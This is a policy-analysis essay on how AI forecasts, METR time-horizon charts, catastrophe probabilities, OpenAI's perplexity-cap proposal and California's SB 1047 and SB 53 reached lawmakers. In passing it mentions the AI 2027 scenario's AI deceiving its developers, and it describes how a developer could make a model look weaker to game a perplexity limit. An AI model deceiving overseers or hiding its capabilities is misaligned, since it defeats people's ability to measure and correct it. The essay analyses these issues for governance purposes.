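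Other parts of the interview suggest that the paper had a mixed effect on Vance. Just before mentioning it, he worried aloud about a world without cybersecurity, in which nobody's bank account is safe, so the security risks may have stayed with him. But on jobs he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and recalled that cash machines hadn't eliminated bank tellers. He had evidently read AI 2027 without adopting its timetable, in which AI goes from useful assistant to superintelligence in about two years.

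Vance was more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, and that is not a major theme of the scenario. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he was still voicing a similar concern in September 2026, about people treating AI as a person, and that he was uneasy about some of its uses. The White House briefing is a much more likely cause of his alarm in April 2026 than a scenario he had read a year before.

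AI 2027 clearly reached Vice President Vance, and it may have made him more willing to discuss a pause, but there is no good evidence that it changed a decision. Its authors could have learned more by spending five minutes asking him what he thought the committee in the story should have done.

### Why a detailed story seems more certain than it is

Each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. Suppose a story has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Readers may find every step convincing, but the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

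People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario was a special case of the first group's. The suspension was easier to believe when the invasion provided a reason for it.

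Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of "literally this scenario happening" is extremely small. He also said that some readers think the authors are more confident than they are, though he thinks most don't. But many people heard about the scenario from others who had good reason to leave out the qualifications. The New York Times presented one possible future as the forecast when it headlined one version of his interview "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

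Critics have also objected to the format itself. Sun describes an argument by Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang that AI 2027 uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable and hides people's power to change course. This matters especially for officials, who might conclude from a story in which each event follows from the last that they have nothing left to decide. The choice of endings partly answers the objection, but it is the only choice the reader gets, and it comes late in the story, in a scene set in a committee room.

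Kokotajlo himself worries that AI companies will cite the scenario to raise money or justify cutting corners, saying that China or a less careful rival would otherwise win. But he argues that companies would find another excuse without it, and that the public needs to know where AI might be heading.

Eli Lifland, another author, defends the detail in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific future is useful even if that future is unlikely. Sun doubts many of the predictions but also admires the authors for attaching dates that can prove them wrong, which a general warning that AI may soon be very powerful lacks.

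Both sides have a point, and publishing several scenarios would help. If an official reads one story in which AI research speeds up sharply and another in which it doesn't, neither looks inevitable, and the official can watch for the first event that differs between them. The authors held a contest for alternative scenarios, but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor. They could also have put a rough probability beside each major turning point, though this would have made the story less fun to read.

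### How the forecast has held up

The title AI 2027 suggests a more precise date than the authors claimed. The opening calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. According to Lifland, when they started writing, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event was as likely as not to have happened. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later.

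Kokotajlo's estimate kept changing. In late 2025 he gave a date of around 2030. By July 2026 he expected AI to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). That is a little over a year later than in the scenario. These estimates don't all refer to the same milestone, so they show only roughly how far he moved. Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence arrives, but the scenario's title stays the same. An official who remembers only "2027" therefore has an outdated version of a forecast that was already more cautious than its title.

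The scenario's first predictions slightly overestimated AI progress. In the scenario, AI agents in mid-2025 score 65% on a test of basic computer tasks and 85% on a set of real software problems. The best actual scores that summer were about 60% and 75%.

The scenario was more accurate about 2026. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits the team with predicting the rapid takeover of programming by AI agents early that year, and "something like" the fight over Anthropic's Fable model. The government also became more involved in releases, as it did in the scenario. It acted against Anthropic in June and, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had also expected no meaningful regulation of AI. Whether they were right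 is arguable, given the voluntary June order and the compulsory action against Anthropic.

Alexander co-wrote the scenario, so an independent assessment would be worth more. The successes so far also provide little evidence about the scenario's most important claims. As of early December 2026, the theft of the model, the discovery that AI is deceiving its developers and the committee's decision are all still in the future. Someone could correctly predict that agents would write most software and still be wrong about whether those agents would ever turn against anyone.

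Kokotajlo had already earned some credibility with a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. It anticipated several developments, including American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but it also got many things wrong. A good record makes a forecaster worth reading, but it gives only limited support for predictions about superintelligence because nobody has a record on that subject yet.

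### From prediction to proposal

*AI 2040*, the sequel that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends what officials should do. Its "Plan A", which the team describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction", imagines the American and Chinese governments agreeing to slow AI research so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. People who see only the title could easily think the team had pushed its forecast back by 13 years, when 2040 is the date it hopes governments can achieve.

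Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan's four principles. Countries would gain time by avoiding sudden bursts of AI progress. AI developers would publish nearly everything about their research so that others could check it. Companies and countries that are behind could catch up, which would prevent a few people from controlling the most powerful systems. If the agreement collapsed, countries would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could use them to race even faster.

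This answers Vance's question about China much better than AI 2027 did, because China would also have to slow down and each country could check on the other. The authors argue that this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Kokotajlo now also thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American research would slow them too. Vance's objection still stands if he is wrong about that.

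The plan also contains smaller steps that a legislator's office could turn into a bill without waiting for a treaty, such as tracking advanced chips and protecting whistleblowers. AI 2027 described a disaster but gave staffers nothing as easy to draft into a bill.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it did happen. These numbers make the uncertainty much harder to miss than in the first scenario. But a politician may not want to champion a plan that its own author compares to Russian roulette, even though he argues that every alternative is worse.

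The plan would also transform daily life. In the story, by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work and the rest live comfortably on a dividend from AI. Such details help readers imagine the result, but they also give opponents something to attack. A legislator who favours inspecting data centres might not want to defend a future in which nearly all constituents have lost their jobs. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", but supporters of faster AI development had already dismissed the plan as the work of "doomers". Axios' *First look* (2026) summed it up as a call to "slow everything down", which leaves out the enormous growth the authors expect along the way.

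### Films

Decision-makers also bring their own stories. On 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House committee that deals with competition with China, its top Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix*. He described the scene as the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army" and called it a wake-up call for Congress (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He then announced that he was working on the AGI Safety Act, a bill to require highly capable AI to be "aligned with human values".

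The clip can hardly have caused the bill, since Krishnamoorthi was already working on it. It gave colleagues a quick way to picture a danger that takes several pages to explain, but it does not help anyone define "aligned" or test for it. Within a few sentences, Krishnamoorthi also turned a film about people losing control of machines into an argument about which country controls them, saying that China was trying to dominate such AI and would use it to suppress Americans. AI 2027 may have been open to the same misreading, though its authors had worked much harder to prevent it.

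Fiction can affect people more than facts do, at least in the short term. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment on American climate policy with about 6,000 participants. Learning about a major climate law raised participants' belief that government is responsive to citizens by 0.07 standard deviations, but watching a short fictional story about the campaigners behind such a law raised it by 0.5. The story also increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19%, while information about the law had no effect on climate advocacy. The participants were not officials, however, and the story showed people succeeding, which most films about AI do not.

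The best example of a film affecting policy is *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that President Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

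The idea behind the film came partly from Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, whom the screenwriters consulted while writing it. Ware had warned in a 1967 paper that networked computers would be vulnerable to intruders. His warning reached the president 16 years later, through the film, and Vessey still needed specialists to tell him whether it was true.

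## Numbers and charts

Numbers are probably the easiest kind of evidence to repeat. A single figure fits into a speech, sounds precise, and lets a politician compare this year with last year without knowing how anyone measured it. People also tend to treat a rising line on a chart as a forecast, because they imagine it continuing. But people who repeat a number can drop the conditions it depends on as easily as they can with a slogan.

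### METR's time-horizon chart

Perhaps the best-known chart in AI policy comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The chart plots each model's release date against its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

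p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for more reliable work is much shorter. If b is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks.

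METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. It was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. That is about ten and a half doublings in six years. The general formula is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon at the start, t is now the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. If the doubling time is seven months, the horizon doubles about 1.7 times a year (12/7), which multiplies it by about 3.3. A one-hour horizon would become 3.3 hours after one year and nearly 11 hours after two.

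Progress has since sped up. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months, a rate that multiplies the horizon by almost seven each year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024, around when companies began training models to reason at length.

Small differences in the doubling time produce very different forecasts. Starting from 12 hours, two years of doubling every seven months gives about 130 hours, or three working weeks. Doubling every 4.3 months gives about 575 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. An official who sees only the line can't tell which doubling time the forecaster chose or how much the forecast depends on that choice.

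### Where the chart runs out

METR has had trouble measuring the newest models. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An Anthropic article reposted by 53AI quotes METR as estimating "at least" 16 hours for the model. METR had added no newer model by mid-August.

To find the point at which a model fails half the time, testers need tasks that it often fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even its enlarged set has relatively few such tasks for the latest models. The chart was therefore least informative about Mythos, the model that was alarming the White House at the time.

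METR also warns against several common misreadings. A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The figure also doesn't mean that a model can do a day and a half of any office job, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. The people in the comparison resemble new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the work as a whole.

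Even "half the time" is easy to misunderstand. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A government office that tried such a model on one kind of task might therefore find it completely reliable or completely useless.

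Values from METR's chart already appear in material written for Congress. In *AI Safety Briefing*, a four-page handout that urges Congress to act, Torres (2026) lists four of them, from about three seconds in 2019 to 12 hours in early 2026. Torres notes that they refer to 50% success but doesn't mention that the tasks are mainly software tasks. Next to them, Torres puts a claim from a separate study by MIT researchers that AI is improving across more than 3,000 job categories. A reader could easily conclude that AI can now do 12 hours of work in almost any job.

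Torres also writes that "the rate of AI improvement" is doubling roughly every four months, citing both METR and the MIT study. METR measured task length, while the MIT study, according to the same page, found that failure rates were halving only every 2.4 to 3.2 years. Both results can be right because they measure different things, but the headline includes only the faster one.

Government technical bodies have used the method more carefully. The UK's AI Security Institute applied it to hacking tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and estimated a doubling time of about eight months. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* states that AI agents could reliably complete half-hour programming tasks. That figure probably comes from METR's 80% horizon, which would explain why it is so much lower than the figures in the handout. No law or executive order seems to rely on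 the chart, and there is little public evidence that it changed a particular decision.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

On the first page of the handout, Torres also gives "a 10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe" as an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. On the last page, Torres presents this one person's estimate as what "the CEOs building these systems say".

The handout doesn't date the estimate or explain what it covers. Amodei gave it on a podcast in October 2023, and he included people misusing AI, countries fighting over it, and models going wrong by themselves. Torres puts the estimate between a definition of superintelligence and a statement that nobody can reliably control such systems, so most readers would probably take it as the chance of losing control of AI.

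The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such figures at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but no set of past events resembles AI wiping out humanity. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for policy.

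Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good forecasting record solves the problem, because someone who gives an event a 1% chance and someone who gives it 0.01% will both look right for many years if it doesn't happen. They also argue that a democratic government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a number reasonable people can reject isn't one.

Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of this happening by 2100. The median among forecasters with excellent records on other questions was 0.38%, about eight times lower. Months of discussion barely brought the two groups closer.

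The usual defence of numerical risk estimates is that officials have to judge the risk anyway, and that refusing to give a number only hides the judgement. Scott Alexander, who later rewrote AI 2027, made the general case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). If a testing rule would cost $2 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth, it pays for itself when the chance without the rule is above 2%. An official who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower, or doesn't believe that the rule would work. Unless the official gives a number, others can't tell which of these to argue about.

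This reply is convincing, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable. It also suggests that officials often don't need a precise estimate, since 3% and 25% lead to the same decision in the example. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, so the two sides may not disagree much in practice about cheap measures.

They disagree much more about measures with large downsides. Torres recommends prohibiting superintelligent AI until scientists have proved it safe, and whether that is worth the lost benefits depends heavily on the size of the risk. An analyst who uses a probability there should at least say whose it is, what event it covers, by what date, and how far other informed estimates differ. "One company head's 2023 guess was 10 to 25%, and a group of good forecasters said under 1% for a narrower disaster" is less memorable, but easier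 to defend under hostile questioning.

### How officials respond to numbers

Advice on writing for politicians usually recommends local figures and costs. Purtle and colleagues tested this in March and April 2021 by emailing US state legislators about child abuse and other childhood traumas that damage health later in life. They randomly assigned the 50 states to one of three versions of the email. The first gave national figures on how common the problem was, the second gave figures for the legislator's own state, and the third gave the state figures plus what abuse cost that state's public services.

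The first email reached 6,509 legislators. Of those who received the version with costs, 22.8% opened it, compared with 18.5% for the national version and 14.9% for the version with local figures only. The gain over the national version came entirely from Democrats, 28.4% of whom opened the version with costs and 19.3% the national one. Among Republicans, 17.4% opened the version with costs and 17.8% the national one. Local figures without costs seemed to put Republicans off, since only 11.3% opened that version.

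Legislators had said they wanted the opposite. In a 2017 survey, they called local data and economic evidence extremely important, and Republicans were especially likely to do so. Their stated preferences are evidently a poor predictor of which emails they open.

Purtle and colleagues attribute the trial's effect to the words "economic impact" in the subject line, because recipients decide whether to open an email before they see the figures in it. The trial therefore doesn't show that the figures persuaded anyone. About 3% of recipients clicked through to the one-page policy brief, and the rate hardly differed among the three versions. Sixteen legislators asked for a consultation after the first email.

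The effect on opening is also less certain than the large sample suggests. Legislators in the same state tend to behave alike, and the trial had only 50 states to assign. When the researchers allowed for this, the differences among the three versions were no longer statistically significant. The party difference is worth testing again but too uncertain to justify leaving costs out of material for Republicans.

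Even this paper contains a number that could mislead readers. Its abstract describes an opening rate of 22.8% as 42.6% higher than one of 14.8%, when the ordinary calculation gives 54%. The researchers seem to have divided the difference by the midpoint of the two rates. A reader would need to see both rates to notice the discrepancy.

Other officials read the numbers but have trouble taking their size into account. In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024), Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked US government officials to judge how much various programmes were worth. The officials valued programmes with larger effects more highly, but by much less than the difference in effects would justify. They did not consider a programme that helped ten times as many people to be nearly ten times as valuable. Members of the public were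 even less sensitive to the size of the effects.

Toma and Bell then tried two simple aids. One showed two programmes side by side instead of separately, and the other converted a programme's total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. Both made officials more sensitive to the size of the effects. The experiment measured survey answers, not real budgets, but the aids take almost no effort to use.

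Analysts could easily adapt both for AI. In the invented hacking test, "broke in seven times out of ten" means little to someone who doesn't know whether that is high. Adding that a rival model broke in once out of ten makes the difference clear. Similarly, an official may find it hard to judge whether $50 million a year is a lot for a testing institute, but can compare $1 million per model with what a company spends on training one. (These costs are invented.) The analyst who chooses the comparison has some influence over the official's conclusion, as does whoever chooses the options in a decision memo.

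### One number to limit AI

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a single measure, perplexity, to help limit how capable AI becomes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely next words. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss.

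In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own scores and suggested that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI by some agreed amount.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". That phrase is much easier to repeat than "perplexity and other measurements", but it refers only to perplexity.

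A chart of OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5 looks dramatic. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI took the test text from its own code and admits that there isn't much of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the line may come from how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

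The flat part of the line is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use perplexity alone, because it would lead an official to think that AI was barely improving. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But on METR's chart, the time horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about two hours for o3, which OpenAI released well before GPT-5.2.

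The two charts differ because developers train a model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does this. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pretraining, but that o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127.

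This was one of the main objections in Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems.

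Pachocki had already conceded part of this. The essay lists as a difficulty that perplexity doesn't account for progress outside pretraining. It also lists three others: companies' scores are hard to compare, a model's abilities can't be read from its score, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning once they could no longer improve pretraining.

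A company could game a limit based on perplexity by making a strong model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a simple example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Perplexity depends on the probability that the model gives to each piece of the test text. If a company trained a model never to produce the letter Z, the model would give zero probability to any text containing one, and its perplexity on that text would be infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, or with a company that had an ordinary technical reason to change how it trains its models.

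Larsen and colleagues, who work at the group behind AI 2027, support the proposal anyway. They think it would slow progress somewhat and give companies a first standard to improve on. Besides gaming, they worry most that researchers would keep discovering better training methods during the pause. A company that left the agreement or stole those methods could then catch up very quickly, so Larsen and colleagues would like to limit that research too.

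Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone but weaker against the combination Pachocki described. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but considered it much better than training compute, which some existing laws use. Tenobrus's reason was that companies are learning to get more out of the same computing power.

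A legislator couldn't turn either company's chart into a rule yet. Constantin notes that the Altman and Brockman essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily put together one set of test text for all the companies, but nobody has named that body.

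## Expert reports and draft text for laws

A bill with a perplexity limit would need text that sets the limit, defines the terms and states the accompanying duties. Some analysts write such text themselves, publishing a definition, a numerical threshold or a complete clause. ControlAI, for example, helped to draft an amendment for British MPs.

Draft text can affect a law even if hardly any legislators read the analysis behind it, because only the sponsor or one staffer has to find the text and put it in the bill. It saves a busy office the hardest part of the work. It also influences what people argue about afterwards. Once a bill defines risky models by the computing power used to train them, lobbyists and committee staff mostly argue over whether the threshold is too high or too low. Someone who thinks computing power is the wrong measure has to offer another measure that is just as easy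 to write down.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before training a model, developers would have had to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have required them to hire outside auditors and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen these requirements.

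Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules didn't depend on whether a model was used for high-risk work, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

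The same day, Newsom asked three experts to lead work on better rules (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and that her AI startup had raised $230 million. A governor who chooses the experts has some influence over their advice, but the reviewers of their draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill.

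Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version on 17 June. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those disclosures, that the state collect reports of incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. They did not endorse any bill. In the final version, they added new evidence that models were getting closer to helping novices make biological weapons, and strengthened their criticism of rules that rely only on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model.

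### From recommendations to SB 53

Wiener had already introduced another bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster, and the state Senate passed it 37–0 in May. In July, Wiener expanded it into a transparency bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the experts' report may have encouraged him to go ahead.

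The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project proposed the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter in which the groups and their allies match the experts' recommendations to particular provisions. Comparing the bill's July and final versions shows which provisions survived.

| Subject | Experts' advice | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
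|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risks | Publish a safety protocol, and a report on each new model | Similar duties for the largest companies, and a much shorter report for others |
| Outside checks | Third-party assessment, and legal protection for independent researchers | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits, but the largest companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
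| Incidents | Developers must report them and users may | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and risks that break no law | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents |
| Who must comply | Don't use training compute alone, and make the test easy to change | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue; the Attorney General could change the test | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue; only the legislature can change the test |

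Some of the experts' wording also made it into the law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, in which several of the opening findings are nearly identical to the report's key principles. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, considering how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These closely match three considerations that Bommasani and colleagues list for choosing a threshold. Together, the similarities are strong documentary evidence that the report influenced the law's wording.

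Bommasani and colleagues name whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as three key instruments for increasing transparency. The law's finding repeats their sentence but omits third-party evaluations.

Politics explains that change better than evidence does. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025) that it was adding audits to implement the experts' advice. In September, the committee listed the removal of audits among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a higher revenue threshold, the loss of protection for contractors and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to CalMatters, Wiener told a hearing that he had negotiated the late amendments with interested parties "including the administration".

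The narrower definition of an incident is harder to classify. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that officials wouldn't get more reports than they could handle. But the July version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, whereas the final law counts a theft only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model, the developer wouldn't have to tell the state until someone got hurt. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, probably wouldn't count either.

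The Senate passed the final version 29–8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* had argued that the case for signing looked strong, partly because the bill drew on a report Newsom had commissioned.

The report clearly supplied wording for SB 53 and gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign it, but it is less clear that it changed his mind. In 2024 he had objected to SB 1047's threshold based on cost and computing power, yet SB 53 kept the figure of 10^26 operations. The duties on companies changed much more. SB 53 has no requirements for shutdown or audits and no ban on releasing dangerous models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, up from 72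 hours in SB 1047. Newsom might have signed a bill this mild without the report, although Wiener might not have thought to write such a bill.

There is a little evidence from other states. Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. But states that set up such committees were probably more interested in regulating AI to begin with.

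### How to count to 10^26

The United States, the European Union and California have all used training compute to decide which models their rules cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 now uses the same threshold, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25.

For an ordinary language model, developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

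C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes in training. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations. That is just under California's threshold and nine times the EU's. But SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the developer would cross California's threshold by using another 1.1 × 10^25 operations for those. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth, its initial training would take about 9 × 10^24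 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold.

### Where the number came from

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made the formula well known. Its lead author, Jared Kaplan, later criticized OpenAI's perplexity proposal. Kaplan and colleagues found that language models improved predictably as developers increased parameters, data and computing power. This gave policy researchers a reason to treat training compute as a rough early sign of what a model could do.

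In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold that a law might use to define the most capable models. Biden's order adopted the same number that October, although nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that point. The drafters may have taken it from the paper, but 10^26 was also the next power of ten above the largest models of the time (Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4).

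The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was also meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined a better one. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 still defines a frontier model with the order's exact phrase, "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 53 left out the lower threshold for biological models, though it would have partly answered Newsom's objection about small specialised models.

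The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can contest this. Regulators can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to such models.

### Why lawmakers like it and researchers don't

Bommasani and colleagues explain the appeal of thresholds based on training compute. Methods for measuring compute are fairly well established, and a company can estimate it before training starts, so it knows early whether it must comply. Data centre operators may be able to check the figure. A high threshold also spares small firms and universities, which makes a bill easier to defend. Outsiders may also be able to check tests of dangerous abilities by repeating them, but nobody can run these tests until the model exists, and experts still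 disagree about which ones to trust.

But training compute is a weak indicator of danger. Bommasani and colleagues note that it doesn't reflect how many people use a model or for what. Developers now also improve models by letting them reason longer when they answer, which doesn't count as training. And a company can train a small model on the output of a large one, which makes it unclear which operations to count.

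Training methods also keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI researchers estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls eightfold in two years, so a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 1.25 × 10^25 and fall outside California's law. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models as companies spend more, but it also misses more models with capabilities that once seemed worrying.

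Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Bommasani and colleagues take nearly the same position as Heim and Koessler.

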